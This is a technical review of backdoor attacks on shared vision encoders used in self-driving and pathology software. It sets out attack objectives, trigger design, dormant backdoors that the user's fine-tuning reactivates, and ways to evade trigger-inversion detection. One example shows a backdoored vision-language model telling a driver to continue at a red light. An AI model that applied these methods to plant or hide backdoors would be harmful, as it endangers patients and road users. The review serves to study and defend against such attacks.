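# Backdoor Threats in Vision Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving and Digital Pathology

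## What a backdoor is and how driving and pathology use shared encoders

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, object or event the attacker chose. The model works normally on all other inputs. Backdoors are a particular concern in computer vision because developers often start from a foundation model, a large model that another organisation has pretrained on broad data, and adapt it to their own task. They increasingly build software for self-driving cars and digital pathology (the computer analysis of scanned tissue slides) this way, so a backdoor in one popular foundation model may reach many products.

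Developers usually reuse the encoder, the part of a vision model that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that summarises the image. Images with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. A smaller component then uses the embedding to produce an answer, such as "stop sign" or "tumour". If *E* is the encoder and *h* is the smaller component, the model's output for an image *x* is *h*(*E*(*x*)). A downstream model is a model built for a particular task on top of a pretrained encoder.

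Fine-tuning means further training of a pretrained model on a new task. A developer who works with a frozen encoder leaves the weights of *E* (the numbers that training sets) unchanged and trains only *h*. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights, including the encoder's. If a trigger moves every image to roughly the same embedding, any *h* on top of the frozen encoder will give roughly the same answer for every triggered image, whatever the task, because its only input is the embedding. Full fine-tuning may overwrite the link between trigger and embedding, but it does not always do so.

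### The BadNets experiment

Research on backdoors in neural networks largely starts from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a study of traffic signs. *BadNets* considers a user who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and checks only its accuracy. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits *BadNets* as the first backdoor poisoning attack and notes that another group published a similar idea at the same time.

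An attacker could build a backdoor from two networks, one that classifies an image and one that checks it for a trigger, with a final layer that overrides the classification when the second network detects the trigger. The attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user specifies the architecture. But one network can learn both jobs through ordinary training if the training examples reward it for doing so. Gu and colleagues used data poisoning, which means inserting or changing training examples. They put the trigger on copies of training images, gave the copies the label they wanted the model to output, and added them to the training set. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that an attacker has poisoned.

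The first attack targeted a classifier of handwritten digits and used a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Across 90 versions of the attack, the error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the model gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of triggered digits.

They then backdoored a detector that finds US traffic signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The three backdoored detectors, one for each trigger, labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with the trigger on them as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained detector. However, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3%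 to 76.3% in the detector with the bomb trigger. A buyer who checked each class separately might have noticed this drop, but would have had no reason to suspect that a sticker could change how the detector classified a sign.

Gu and colleagues also put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The experiment used one photograph and no vehicle, so it doesn't show how a car would have responded to the wrong label.

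The last part of the study is the most relevant to shared encoders. Gu and colleagues took a US traffic-sign detector with a backdoor that made it assign any triggered sign to a random wrong class, and retrained it on clean pictures of Swedish signs. As was common at the time, they froze the image-processing layers and trained only the layers after them. On ordinary Swedish signs, the resulting model was slightly more accurate than one without the backdoor (74.9% against 72.7%). On triggered signs, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the model without the backdoor still reached 70.2%.

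So the backdoor survived, but in a much weaker form than in the US detector, which had classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. It survived because some neurons in the last frozen layer, which fired only when the trigger was present, also fired in the Swedish model. When Gu and colleagues amplified these neurons twentyfold before handing the model over, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs dropped to 45.1%, but accuracy on ordinary ones also fell, to 68.3%.

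### Adversarial examples and accidental shortcuts

Two other failures look like backdoors from the outside. One is the adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, without tampering with the model. NIST classifies such attacks as "evasion" and places them after deployment, whereas a backdoor requires an intervention in training as well as a trigger in the later input. An attacker with a backdoor can choose any trigger, including an inconspicuous one, while the maker of an adversarial example has to search for a change that works on the given model. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, since classifiers are meant to treat inputs with certain properties differently.

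An accidental shortcut can also resemble a backdoor. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, uses the term for a model's reliance on a convenient cue that does not represent the clinical relation of interest, so the model fails when the cue disappears or reverses. A well-documented possible shortcut in pathology is the signature a hospital leaves in its images, which arises because laboratories stain tissue differently and scan it on different machines.

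de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly this signature shapes the embeddings of ten pathology encoders. For each image they took the 50 images with the closest embeddings, and divided the number that shared its cancer type by the number that shared its medical centre. A ratio above 1 means that biology outweighs the hospital. Only one encoder exceeded 1, with a ratio of 1.2. From the embeddings of another encoder, a simple classifier could name the right one of five centres in 99.3% of cases.

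The hospital signature also affected cancer classification. De Jong and colleagues tested a classifier that copies the label of an image's nearest neighbours, and when it got the cancer type wrong, they checked which hospitals the misleading neighbours came from. If the hospital made no difference, a fifth of them would have come from the same hospital as the image being classified. For the worst encoder, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The review cautions that being able to identify the hospital from an embedding does not by itself prove that a given downstream model relies on that information.

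Shortcuts and backdoors can both pass from an encoder to the models built on it. *HERO* (2026), which presents a newer pathology encoder, states that any downstream model inherits whatever information about centre, scanner or stain the encoder stores. Hospital signatures occur in real data, so a test on slides from a new hospital can expose a model's dependence on them, and developers can train against it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) does so with matched tiles of the same tissue under several stains and scanners. Developers cannot do the same for a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows, because they cannot assemble matched examples with and without it.

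### From camera to planner

In a driving system, an encoder turns each camera frame into an embedding that several components may use. A detector draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and signs and labels them. A segmentation model assigns pixels to objects, which gives the outline of each one. Some newer systems add a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text or actions. A planner then uses these outputs to choose a path and a speed.

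Even within a single component, several parts can share an encoder. In the detector that Gu and colleagues attacked, one feature extractor served both the part that proposed regions of interest and the part that classified them. Segmentation models have a similar structure. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes SAM2, a model with uses in both autonomous driving and digital pathology. Its image encoder embeds the video frame, and a separate prompt encoder embeds the point, box or rough mask that a user provides to indicate the object. A decoder combines the two embeddings to outline the object, and a memory of earlier frames lets the model follow the object through the video.

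*BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that vision-language models also commonly use a pretrained encoder to process images. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) gives this as the reason one compromised vision-language encoder can spread a backdoor to all downstream tasks.

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts how a scene will develop, and a controller can use it in planning to compare possible actions. According to *When the World Lies* (2026), world models are expensive to train and teams have also started to share them as reusable components, although the practice is less advanced than with vision encoders.

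An error in the encoder does not always lead to a dangerous manoeuvre, because the planner may also have a map, a radar return or earlier frames that contradict a false speed-limit sign. But if the detector and the segmentation model use the same embedding, one error can make both wrong, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

### From slide to diagnosis

A scanned pathology slide is far too large for an encoder to process in one piece, so software cuts it into small square images, called tiles, that the encoder processes one at a time. *A whole-slide foundation model for digital pathology from real-world data* (Xu, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) used tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, and its largest slide yielded 70,121 of them. The encoder produces an embedding for each tile, and a slide aggregator then combines all the embeddings into one result for the slide, such as a cancer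 subtype or the likely presence of a mutation.

In the system that Xu and colleagues built, the aggregator has two steps. A slide encoder first adjusts each tile's embedding in the light of all the others, so that patterns across the whole tissue can count. An attention layer then forms a weighted average

$$s = \sum_i a_i z_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i a_i = 1,$$

where $z_i$ is the adjusted embedding of tile $i$ and $a_i$ its weight. Other systems leave out the slide encoder and use only the attention layer.

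How much a backdoor in the tile encoder affects the slide's result depends on the weight given to each tile. If all 70,121 tiles counted equally, one triggered tile would contribute about 0.0014% of the average and hardly matter. But an attention layer can place most of its weight on a few tiles, which is useful because a tumour may occupy a small part of the tissue. To hide a tumour, an attacker would have to affect those heavily weighted tiles. A high success rate on single tiles therefore does not necessarily cause wrong results for slides.

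### Why developers share encoders, and what an accuracy test misses

Xu and colleagues pretrained their model on about 1.38 billion tiles from 171,189 slides, which came from more than 30,000 patients and 28 cancer centres. Few hospitals or companies could assemble such a collection or pay for the computation. Labels are also scarce because a pathologist has to examine the tissue to provide them. Self-supervised learning pretrains a model on images without labels, and the developer of a downstream model then needs far fewer labelled examples. Xu and colleagues released their weights for anyone to use. They also found that cancer subtyping worked about as well with the slide encoder frozen as with it unfrozen, so users can skip training the encoder further for that task.

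In 2017, Gu and colleagues similarly contrasted weeks of training on many processors with a few hours of fine-tuning on one. Attackers can also save by fine-tuning an existing model. Zhang and colleagues assume an adversary who downloads a public segmentation model, fine-tunes it with a backdoor and publishes the result, at a small fraction of the original pretraining cost.

A developer who downloads an encoder will normally measure its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Gu and colleagues include this check in their definition of the attack. The user accepts the model if its accuracy on held-out data reaches some threshold, so the attacker must meet that threshold. Since no held-out image contains the trigger, a backdoored model and a clean one can give the same answer on every image. Neither a stricter threshold nor ten times as many test images of the same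 kind will separate them. The developer cannot add the trigger to the test because it could be almost any shape, colour or object, in any position.

Users usually can't rely on inspecting the training data either. Zhang and colleagues note that providers often publish weights but keep the data private to protect privacy or intellectual property, which makes a backdoored release hard to audit. Some attackers also plant a dormant backdoor, which does not respond to its trigger until the user fine-tunes the model, so testing the downloaded version would find nothing even with the right trigger. Specialised detection methods include trigger inversion, which searches for a small input change that forces one output or embedding. Finding such a change can be a sign of a backdoor.

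### Three positions for an attacker

How an attacker gets a backdoor into a product depends on where in this chain the attacker stands.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker controls | Who inherits the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies poisoned data | Some training examples, and sometimes their labels, but neither the training process nor the weights | Whoever trains on the data, and everyone who builds on the resulting encoder |
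| Releases altered weights | The encoder and its training up to the moment of release, but nothing that users do afterwards | Every downstream model that starts from this copy, unless further training erases the backdoor |
| Adapts a clean model for a client | The data, training process and final weights of one adapted model | The client and the client's users; the original encoder stays clean |

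NIST separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) applies the same division to attacks on vision encoders, some of which poison the pretraining images while others modify the encoder directly. An altered encoder is one whose weights the attacker has changed before the user receives it. An attacker who makes one has much more freedom than one who only supplies data and depends on someone else's training to pick up the pattern, because the maker can choose the training objective and check the backdoor before release.

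A malicious contractor who adapts a clean model for one client has the most control over the finished system but affects the fewest systems. This attack resembles the outsourced training in BadNets. A client can therefore end up with a backdoored system even after getting a well-known encoder from a trustworthy source.

A released model includes its weights, the definition of its architecture, and code that users run. Users who reuse the model therefore trust its provider for the program logic as well as the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) examines backdoors in the architecture definition and code.

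In all these positions, the attacker still needs the trigger to appear in the input later. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. On a road, adding the trigger can be as easy as putting a sticker on a sign. In pathology, someone would need access to the glass slide, the scanner or the image file, unless the trigger is something that already occurs in the images.

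### Measuring whether a backdoor works

The usual measure is the attack success rate: the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output, the target. It has a weakness that matters a great deal in pathology, where many tasks have only two answers. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, report a stricter measure beside it. This flip rate is the share of inputs outside the target class that the trigger moves from a non-target answer to the target. In symbols, with $f$ for the model, $x+\delta$ for an image with the trigger, $y$ for the true class and $t$ for the target,

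$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{f(x+\delta)=t\}}{\#\{\text{all } x\}},$$

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\#\{y \neq t,\; f(x) \neq t,\; f(x+\delta)=t\}}{\#\{y \neq t\}}.$$

If 500 of 1,000 tiles show tumour and the target label is "no tumour", a clean model with 90% accuracy in both classes correctly labels 450 healthy tiles "no tumour" and mislabels 50 tumour tiles the same way. With a trigger that has no effect, the model still labels 500 of the 1,000 tiles "no tumour", so the attack success rate is 50%, but the flip rate is zero because no label has changed.

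The table compares this model with two backdoored models that have the same clean accuracy. In the weak case, the trigger changes the answer on 90 tumour tiles and has no other effect. In the strong case, the model labels every triggered tile "no tumour".

| Model | Healthy tiles called "no tumour" | Tumour tiles called "no tumour" | Attack success rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 450 | 50 | 50% | 0% |
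| Weak backdoor | 450 | 140 | 59% | 18% |
| Strong backdoor | 500 | 500 | 100% | 90% |

Even a perfect attack can reach a flip rate of only 90% here, because the model already missed 50 tumour tiles without the trigger. The flip rate therefore depends slightly on clean accuracy, but neither the model's own mistakes nor healthy tiles count as attack successes.

Attack success rate and flip rate differ just as widely in real results. Jin and colleagues tested several attacks on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images from breast cancer patients, with "no tumor" as the target because a missed diagnosis can delay treatment. On images from a hospital that was absent from the fine-tuning data, an older attack, Latent Backdoor, reached an attack success rate of 57.02%. Its flip rate was only 1.89%, so it had almost no effect on the tumour tiles that the model had recognised. Their own attack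 had a success rate of 91.94% and a flip rate of 71.81% in the same test. Attack success rate is less inflated when the model has more possible answers, because fewer images get the target answer without a trigger. On aerial photographs of many kinds of land use, Latent Backdoor had a success rate of 5.43% and a flip rate of 0.14%.

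## Experiments that alter a pretrained encoder before release

An attacker who publishes an altered encoder usually doesn't know what users will build on it. Most attacks of this kind therefore target the embeddings. The attacker takes a clean public encoder and trains it further until every image containing the trigger gets roughly the same chosen embedding, while ordinary images keep roughly their original embeddings.

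### The training objective

Let $E_0$ be the original encoder, $E$ the altered one, $X$ the attacker's own images and $x+\delta$ an image with the trigger. The attacker picks a target image $x^*$ and uses its embedding, $c = E_0(x^*)$, as the point to which triggered images should move. Training then minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L(E) = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \cos\big(E(x+\delta),\, c\big) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \cos\big(E(x),\, E_0(x)\big).$$

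Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term falls as the embeddings of triggered images move towards $c$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, falls as the embeddings of ordinary images return to their original values. The loss uses no labels, so the attacker needs only a collection of images.

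The second term lets the encoder pass the user's accuracy test. A user who trains a classifier $h$ on ordinary images gets nearly the same embeddings as from the unaltered encoder, and therefore nearly the same classifier and test results. For a triggered image, however, $h$ receives an embedding close to $c$ and returns $h(c)$. If the target image shows a speed-limit sign, any sign classifier that recognises it will also label triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. If the user's task has no matching class, triggered images still tend to get the same label, but the attacker can't choose it.

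The embedding doesn't have to hit $c$ exactly. Suppose $h$ is a linear classifier that gives class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot z$ for an embedding $z$ and picks the class with the highest score. If it assigns class $t$ to $c$, it also assigns $t$ to every embedding $z$ for which

$$\|z-c\| \;<\; \min_{k \neq t} \frac{(w_t-w_k)\cdot c}{\|w_t-w_k\|}.$$

The right-hand side is the distance from $c$ to the nearest boundary between classes. A classifier with a few well-separated classes therefore tolerates a large miss, but a model that describes the image in detail tolerates much less because a small difference in the embedding can change the description.

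### BadEncoder and the problem of the tight cluster

Jia, Liu and Gong introduced this kind of attack for self-supervised encoders in 2022 and called it BadEncoder. Later researchers have rerun it for comparison, and the results depend heavily on the victim model. In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 encoder that Google had pretrained without labels on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. A classifier built on the altered encoder assigned the attacker's chosen class to 73.71% of images containing the trigger, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 67.76% to 62.95%.

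Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tried BadEncoder on two encoders that vision-language models use. With EVA, the model described the attacker's target for 99% to 100% of triggered images, but with CLIP it did so for only 2.2% on average. The training also damaged CLIP so badly that a user would have rejected it after the first test. Its embeddings of ordinary images had a similarity of only about 0.55 to the original encoder's, and a standard score for caption quality on images without the trigger fell from 91.2 to 3.5.

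Both groups were presenting competing attacks, so these reruns may understate BadEncoder's effectiveness. Liu and Zhang also limited its trigger, a white square, to the same total pixel change as their own much fainter pattern.

BadEncoder's backdoor is also easy to find by trigger inversion. The triggered images all land near one point, whereas a clean encoder's embeddings come together only after a much larger change to the images. Tao and colleagues designed a distribution-preserving attack to avoid such a cluster. As Liu and Zhang describe it, the attack scatters the triggered embeddings within the region that a classifier assigns to the target class. The inequality above shows why a classifier would still predict that class. The attack suits only classification, though, because the scattered embeddings no longer carry the details of one particular target image.

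An attacker can also replace the embedding without any training. *Backdoor in Seconds* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds a small lookup table to existing models. When the trigger appears in a fixed place in the image, the table replaces the embedding of the whole image with a stored one. On a vision transformer that classified traffic signs, the attack success rate was 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.88 percentage points. The table can also improve results on unfamiliar kinds of images, which gives users a reason to accept it. But the table is an extra component, so a user could find it by comparing the model's structure with the original.

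### Encoders inside vision-language models

Liu and Zhang's attack, BadVision, targets the same two encoders, which popular vision-language models keep frozen during their own training. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained on more than 400 million image-text pairs. MiniGPT-4 uses EVA, which learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The embedding these models take as input can be more than 40,000 numbers long, whereas classifiers often use around 512, so the attacker has to control far more detail.

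Data poisoning gave too little control for this purpose. Liu and Zhang tried two poisoning attacks on smaller CLIP encoders, which raised the similarity between triggered images and the target from 0.232 to 0.265 at most.

Before changing any weights, BadVision finds a faint noise pattern that already moves image embeddings towards the target on the clean encoder, so the weights need to change less. Similarity to the target reached only 0.658 with an arbitrary pattern, compared with 0.851 for the full attack. BadVision also adds a third term to the common objective, which trains the encoder to treat other noise patterns as the original encoder would. This makes the backdoor harder to find by trigger inversion.

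The attacker in this experiment used 5,000 general photographs and knew nothing about the user's task. Liu and Zhang counted the attack as successful when the caption included the main content of the target image, such as a cat on a carpet. On triggered images from five collections, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with LLaVA and 98% to 99% of the time with MiniGPT-4.

Comparable noise on unaltered encoders succeeded in about 25% of cases with CLIP and 2% with EVA. An ordinary adversarial example can therefore achieve part of the effect on CLIP, and the altered weights account for the rest.

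On ordinary images, LLaVA's caption score fell slightly, from 91.2 to 86.6, and its accuracy on a common question-answering test hardly changed (78.5% against 78.4%). With the trigger, the caption score was 1.6 and the accuracy 35.1%. That accuracy overstates how much the model could still recognize in the images, because more than a third of the questions on this test and a similar one had yes-or-no answers, which it got right 54% of the time, close to guessing. It answered open questions correctly 14.73% of the time.

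Liu and Zhang then put the encoder they had altered for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA into the 13-billion-parameter version. The attack again succeeded on every triggered image, without further work by the attacker. This is direct evidence that one altered encoder can compromise more than one model.

They also give a driving example, in which the larger LLaVA model was shown a junction with vehicles waiting at a red light and the user asked whether to keep going at the same speed. The clean model answered that the driver must slow down. With the backdoor active, the model said that the driver could continue, and described a tree-lined road with a car on it. This answer was coherent but about the wrong scene, because the encoder had replaced the real one before the language model received it. The example is a single conversation, and the model wasn't controlling a vehicle.

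A second version of the attack has no target image. It moves the embeddings of triggered images away from those of their clean versions and away from one another, so they don't form a cluster. LLaVA's accuracy on one question-answering test fell from 62.4% without the trigger to 0.3% with it. For a system that makes decisions from camera images, such a general failure could be as dangerous as a specific error chosen by the attacker.

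In both versions the trigger is faint noise spread over the whole image, so the attacker needs access to the digital image. On a road, that would mean access to the camera or its data, since a sticker can't reproduce the pattern exactly. Liu and Zhang add that the ordinary processing of images shared online may destroy the trigger.

### Detection, segmentation and a driving test

A backdoor that works in a classifier may fail in a detector, even when the encoder stays frozen. A classifier labels the whole image, whereas a detector has to locate an object and draw a box around it. Liu and colleagues planted older backdoors in ImageNet classifiers and then built detectors on the frozen encoders. The BadNets attack had a success rate of 99.99% in classification and 0.03% in detection. The best of the seven older attacks they tried reached 9.37% in detection.

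Pre-trained Trojan, an attack by Liu and colleagues, makes an object detector report an object that isn't there. In its main form, the attacker poisons the training data and someone else trains the model. Two design choices help the backdoor carry over to detection. The trigger has the colours and texture of the target object, because models for different tasks tend to share the features that respond to texture. The poisoned images also show the trigger on a blank background, so the model associates the target class with the trigger itself. When Liu and colleagues put the same trigger on ordinary photographs instead, the success rate in detection was 20.35%, compared with 88.20% for the full attack.

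They also tested the encoder on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes not used in pretraining. With bananas, umbrellas, oranges and zebras as targets, success rates ranged from 86.6% to 99.0% in detection and from 88.9% to 99.6% in instance segmentation, where the model also marks the object's pixels. The downstream models were about as accurate on ordinary images as those built on a clean encoder.

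The attack was weaker when the attacker altered a finished encoder. On the Google encoder that Liu and colleagues had used for BadEncoder, it succeeded on 98.38% of triggered images in classification but only 37.60% in detection, compared with 0.40% in detection for BadEncoder. Liu and colleagues also altered two larger vision transformers, with 0.1 and 0.6 billion parameters, and the attack's success rates in detection were 52.9% and 55.6%. The classification results for these two models are weak evidence of the attack's effect, because even the clean version of the smaller one assigned the target class to every triggered image. But a clean detector reported the target in only 0.70% of cases.

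In the driving test, the target was a car. Liu and colleagues trained two encoders with the backdoor on ImageNet and used them in the detectors SMOKE and ImVoxelNet, which estimate the 3D positions of vehicles from camera images. They then trained both detectors on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes recorded from a car.

| Detector | Average precision, clean encoder | Average precision, backdoored encoder | Attack success, clean encoder | Attack success, backdoored encoder |
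|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMOKE | 15.56 | 12.93 | 0% | 11.86% |
| ImVoxelNet | 24.10 | 19.10 | 0% | 10.40% |

The attack succeeded far less often than on everyday photographs, and precision fell by 17% in one detector and 21% in the other. These precision figures are for the easiest category of objects and combine how many cars the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. A developer with results from a clean encoder for comparison might notice such a drop. The two detectors sometimes detected a car where there was only a trigger, and a planner that relied on them might brake for it, but Liu and colleagues did not test a planner or a vehicle.

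### Whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning

Many users also train the encoder itself for their task. Clean training data contain no triggered images, so training does not directly penalise the response to the trigger. The backdoor disappears only if the weights that carry it change for other reasons.

Liu and Zhang report only one test of whether BadVision survives fine-tuning on clean data. They fine-tuned the altered CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean photographs, and the attack still succeeded in about 94% of cases. The training was short and used photographs of general subjects, so it may not have changed the encoder much.

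The attack in Pre-trained Trojan weakened much more when Liu and colleagues trained the later stages of the encoder together with the detector, with its success rate falling from 88.20% to below 20%. They kept the first two stages frozen, so even partial fine-tuning removed most of the effect. Clean performance also improved, so the user had no reason to avoid the extra training.

The Latent attack, from 2019, plants the backdoor in layers that the attacker expects users to leave frozen. According to Jin and colleagues, its success rate drops from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tunes all layers.

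In other attacks, fine-tuning is supposed to activate the backdoor. In Hibernated Backdoor, the weight changes that improve the model on clean data should also strengthen its response to the trigger. FAB, first developed for language models, prepares the weights so that later training activates the backdoor. NeuBA makes the trigger produce fixed embedding values, but like Latent, it assumes that part of the encoder stays frozen.

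Jin and colleagues compared these attacks with their own, Poison-then-Hide, under full fine-tuning. In one experiment, the user adapted ImageNet encoders to classify aerial photographs into 45 kinds of scene, and the attacker's target class was "parking lot". The table gives attack success rates before and after the user's training.

| Attack | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after | CLIP before | CLIP after |
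|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 1.27% | 2.26% | 0.74% | 1.88% |
| Hibernated | 6.96% | 12.30% | 2.12% | 2.10% |
| FAB | 97.25% | 22.40% | 99.96% | 2.01% |
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.01% | 87.05% | 6.11% | 60.41% |

With 45 classes, random guessing would pick "parking lot" about 2.2% of the time. All three older attacks ended near this level on CLIP. NeuBA isn't in the table because it is designed to cause any wrong answer, not a particular one. After fine-tuning, the ResNet-50 model with the NeuBA backdoor misclassified 7.46% of triggered images, practically the same as its error rate on ordinary ones (7.43%).

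### How Poison-then-Hide plants a dormant backdoor

Poison-then-Hide has three stages. First, the attacker fine-tunes several copies of a model on data that resemble the user's, to simulate what the user might do. The attacker then searches for a faint pattern that has little effect on the original model but makes the fine-tuned copies give the target answer. This pattern becomes the trigger.

In the second stage, the attacker trains the encoder on correctly labelled task images and on triggered images that carry the target label. Extra loss terms keep the model close to the original. In the third stage, the attacker trains the model to stop giving the target label to triggered images, again without changing much else, and then releases this version.

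The user's own clean training brings the response back, and the second stage seems important for this. Jin and colleagues found that versions of the encoder that had learned the ordinary task better generally had a stronger backdoor after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). They attribute this to the backdoor relying on the same features as the task, which fine-tuning tends to keep. Three other trigger patterns, including random noise, often worked while the attacker was planting the backdoor, but fine-tuning largely erased their effect.

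Jin and colleagues also derive a condition under which success in the rehearsal carries over to the user's model. For a given triggered image, let $\kappa$ be the target's lead over the next-highest score in a rehearsal model. Let $d$ be the distance between that model's weights and the user's final weights, and let $C$ limit how much the scores can change per unit of distance. The user's model also gives the target answer if

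$$\kappa > \sqrt{2}\, C\, d.$$

Searching for a trigger makes $\kappa$ larger. Similar data and training on both sides help keep $d$ small, and several rehearsals improve the chance that one ends up near the user's model. The condition doesn't explain how clean training revives a response the attacker has suppressed, and Jin and colleagues say they have not established that mechanism.

The attack also worked when the attacker used one collection of aerial photographs and the user fine-tuned on another, UC Merced, which also has a "parking lot" class. The flip rate was 87.46% for ResNet-50, 48.91% for CLIP and 39.74% for DINOv2, a widely used self-supervised encoder. The best older targeted attack reached 17.93% on ResNet-50 and less than 6% on the other two.

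Jin and colleagues suggest that CLIP resists the attack better because its embeddings change more during fine-tuning, but their own results, if anything, suggest that CLIP changed less. After training on aerial photographs, the CLIP model still classified 85.20% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while ResNet-50 had dropped from 75.58% to 28.96%.

### The test on lymph-node images

The experiment closest to pathology uses Camelyon17, with "no tumor" as the target. The user fine-tunes the whole model on tiles from hospitals 0 to 2 and then applies it to tiles from hospital 3. The attacker's images also come from Camelyon17, although none of them appears in the user's training set. Only the test hospital is new, so the experiment doesn't test an attacker whose slides come from a different source than the user's.

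| Attack | ResNet-50 success | ResNet-50 flip rate | DINOv2 success | DINOv2 flip rate | CLIP success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 91.94% | 71.81% | 71.54% | 40.47% | 73.32% |
| Hibernated | 88.34% | 63.26% | 48.73% | 13.94% | 60.32% |
| FAB | 87.75% | 58.34% | 51.66% | 23.15% | 63.99% |
| Latent | 57.02% | 1.89% | 33.87% | 2.49% | 45.63% |

The ResNet-50 model with the Poison-then-Hide backdoor classified 87.95% of ordinary tiles from the new hospital correctly, slightly more than the models with the other backdoors. The DINOv2 model classified 99.32% of ordinary tiles correctly, so its high clean accuracy did not reveal the backdoor, which flipped its predictions on 40% of tumour tiles.

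Poison-then-Hide has a much smaller lead here than on aerial photographs. On ResNet-50, the flip rates of Hibernated and FAB are within 14 percentage points of Poison-then-Hide's, and the uncertainty across five runs is about as large (plus or minus 12 points for Poison-then-Hide, 16 for Hibernated and 18 for FAB). In ten paired runs on ResNet-50, Poison-then-Hide's attack success rate was on average 3.56 points higher than Hibernated's, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. On CLIP it was 6.80 points ahead of FAB, but Jin and colleagues do not treat this difference as statistically significant. The finding that a backdoor can work after full fine-tuning on tissue images doesn't depend on which of the three attacks is best.

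Having only two classes also makes it hard to tell whether the backdoor was dormant. Before fine-tuning, the ResNet-50 model gave the target answer for 57.63% of triggered tiles. But its accuracy on ordinary tiles was 54.77%, close to chance, so a model with no backdoor could have had the same success rate. The aerial photographs give clearer evidence because the success rate on them rose from almost zero.

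### What the attacker has to know

To use Poison-then-Hide, an attacker must guess the user's task and what the target class means, and must find similar images. A relatively small number of images can be enough. On photographs of house numbers, an attacker with 3,000 images still succeeded 55.29% of the time against a user who had about 200 times as many.

However, the attacker's and user's images must look alike. In one experiment, the attacker prepared the encoder with photographed house numbers and the user fine-tuned it on handwritten digits. Both datasets had the same ten classes, but the flip rate was 0.04%, compared with 45.22% when the user fine-tuned on house numbers instead. The new model classified 99.39% of ordinary digits correctly, so it had learned the task without activating the backdoor.

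The attack also fails if the user trains on the images that the attacker poisoned, with their correct labels. The success rate was zero when the user's data contained all of these images. When it contained a quarter of them, the rate averaged 46.66%, but varied too much between runs for the average to mean much. An attacker who relies on public images therefore runs some risk of choosing ones that the user also has.

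The attacker chooses the trigger because it fools models fine-tuned from a clean encoder, so part of its effect could be that of an adversarial example. Jin and colleagues don't report how often it fools a user's model built on an untouched encoder. But in the test on aerial photographs, training on the poisoned images with correct labels removed the whole effect, which probably would not have happened if the trigger worked equally well without the altered weights. It remains unclear how much the altered weights contribute for the lymph-node images.

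All the encoders in these experiments were general ones, pretrained mainly on everyday images rather than millions of tissue tiles. Fine-tuning might change a pathology encoder less because it already suits the task. The experiments also used only single tiles, without a slide aggregator. The trigger was again a faint pattern in the digital image. One of the seven defences that Jin and colleagues tried did find and repair the backdoor, but it works only for CLIP.

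### Frozen use and full fine-tuning

A frozen encoder keeps every link the attacker created between trigger and embedding, but whether a link causes harm depends on how the product uses the embeddings. In the experiments, backdoors carried over strongly to captioning and question answering, and to detection and segmentation when the attacker had prepared for those tasks. Backdoors made only for classification mostly disappeared in detectors. Pathology developers often train only a small classifier or slide aggregator on frozen tile embeddings, so an attacker can target them without a dormant backdoor.

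Full fine-tuning can weaken or remove a backdoor that depends on a frozen encoder, as it did with Latent and, in part, Pre-trained Trojan, but it isn't a reliable way to clean an encoder. BadVision survived a short round of training on general photographs, and Poison-then-Hide uses the user's training to activate the backdoor. Training only a small part of the model may not prevent activation either. In a single run with LoRA, which adapts a model through a small number of additional weights, Poison-then-Hide still succeeded 54.98% of the time with only 2.54% of the parameters trained. Jin and colleagues did not test a completely frozen encoder under a new classifier, so it is unknown whether the Poison-then-Hide backdoor would remain dormant there.

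The attacker therefore has to anticipate both how users will adapt the encoder and what they will use it for. This is easier with a popular encoder, because some users will freeze it and others will fine-tune it, so a backdoor that fails for one group may still work for the other.

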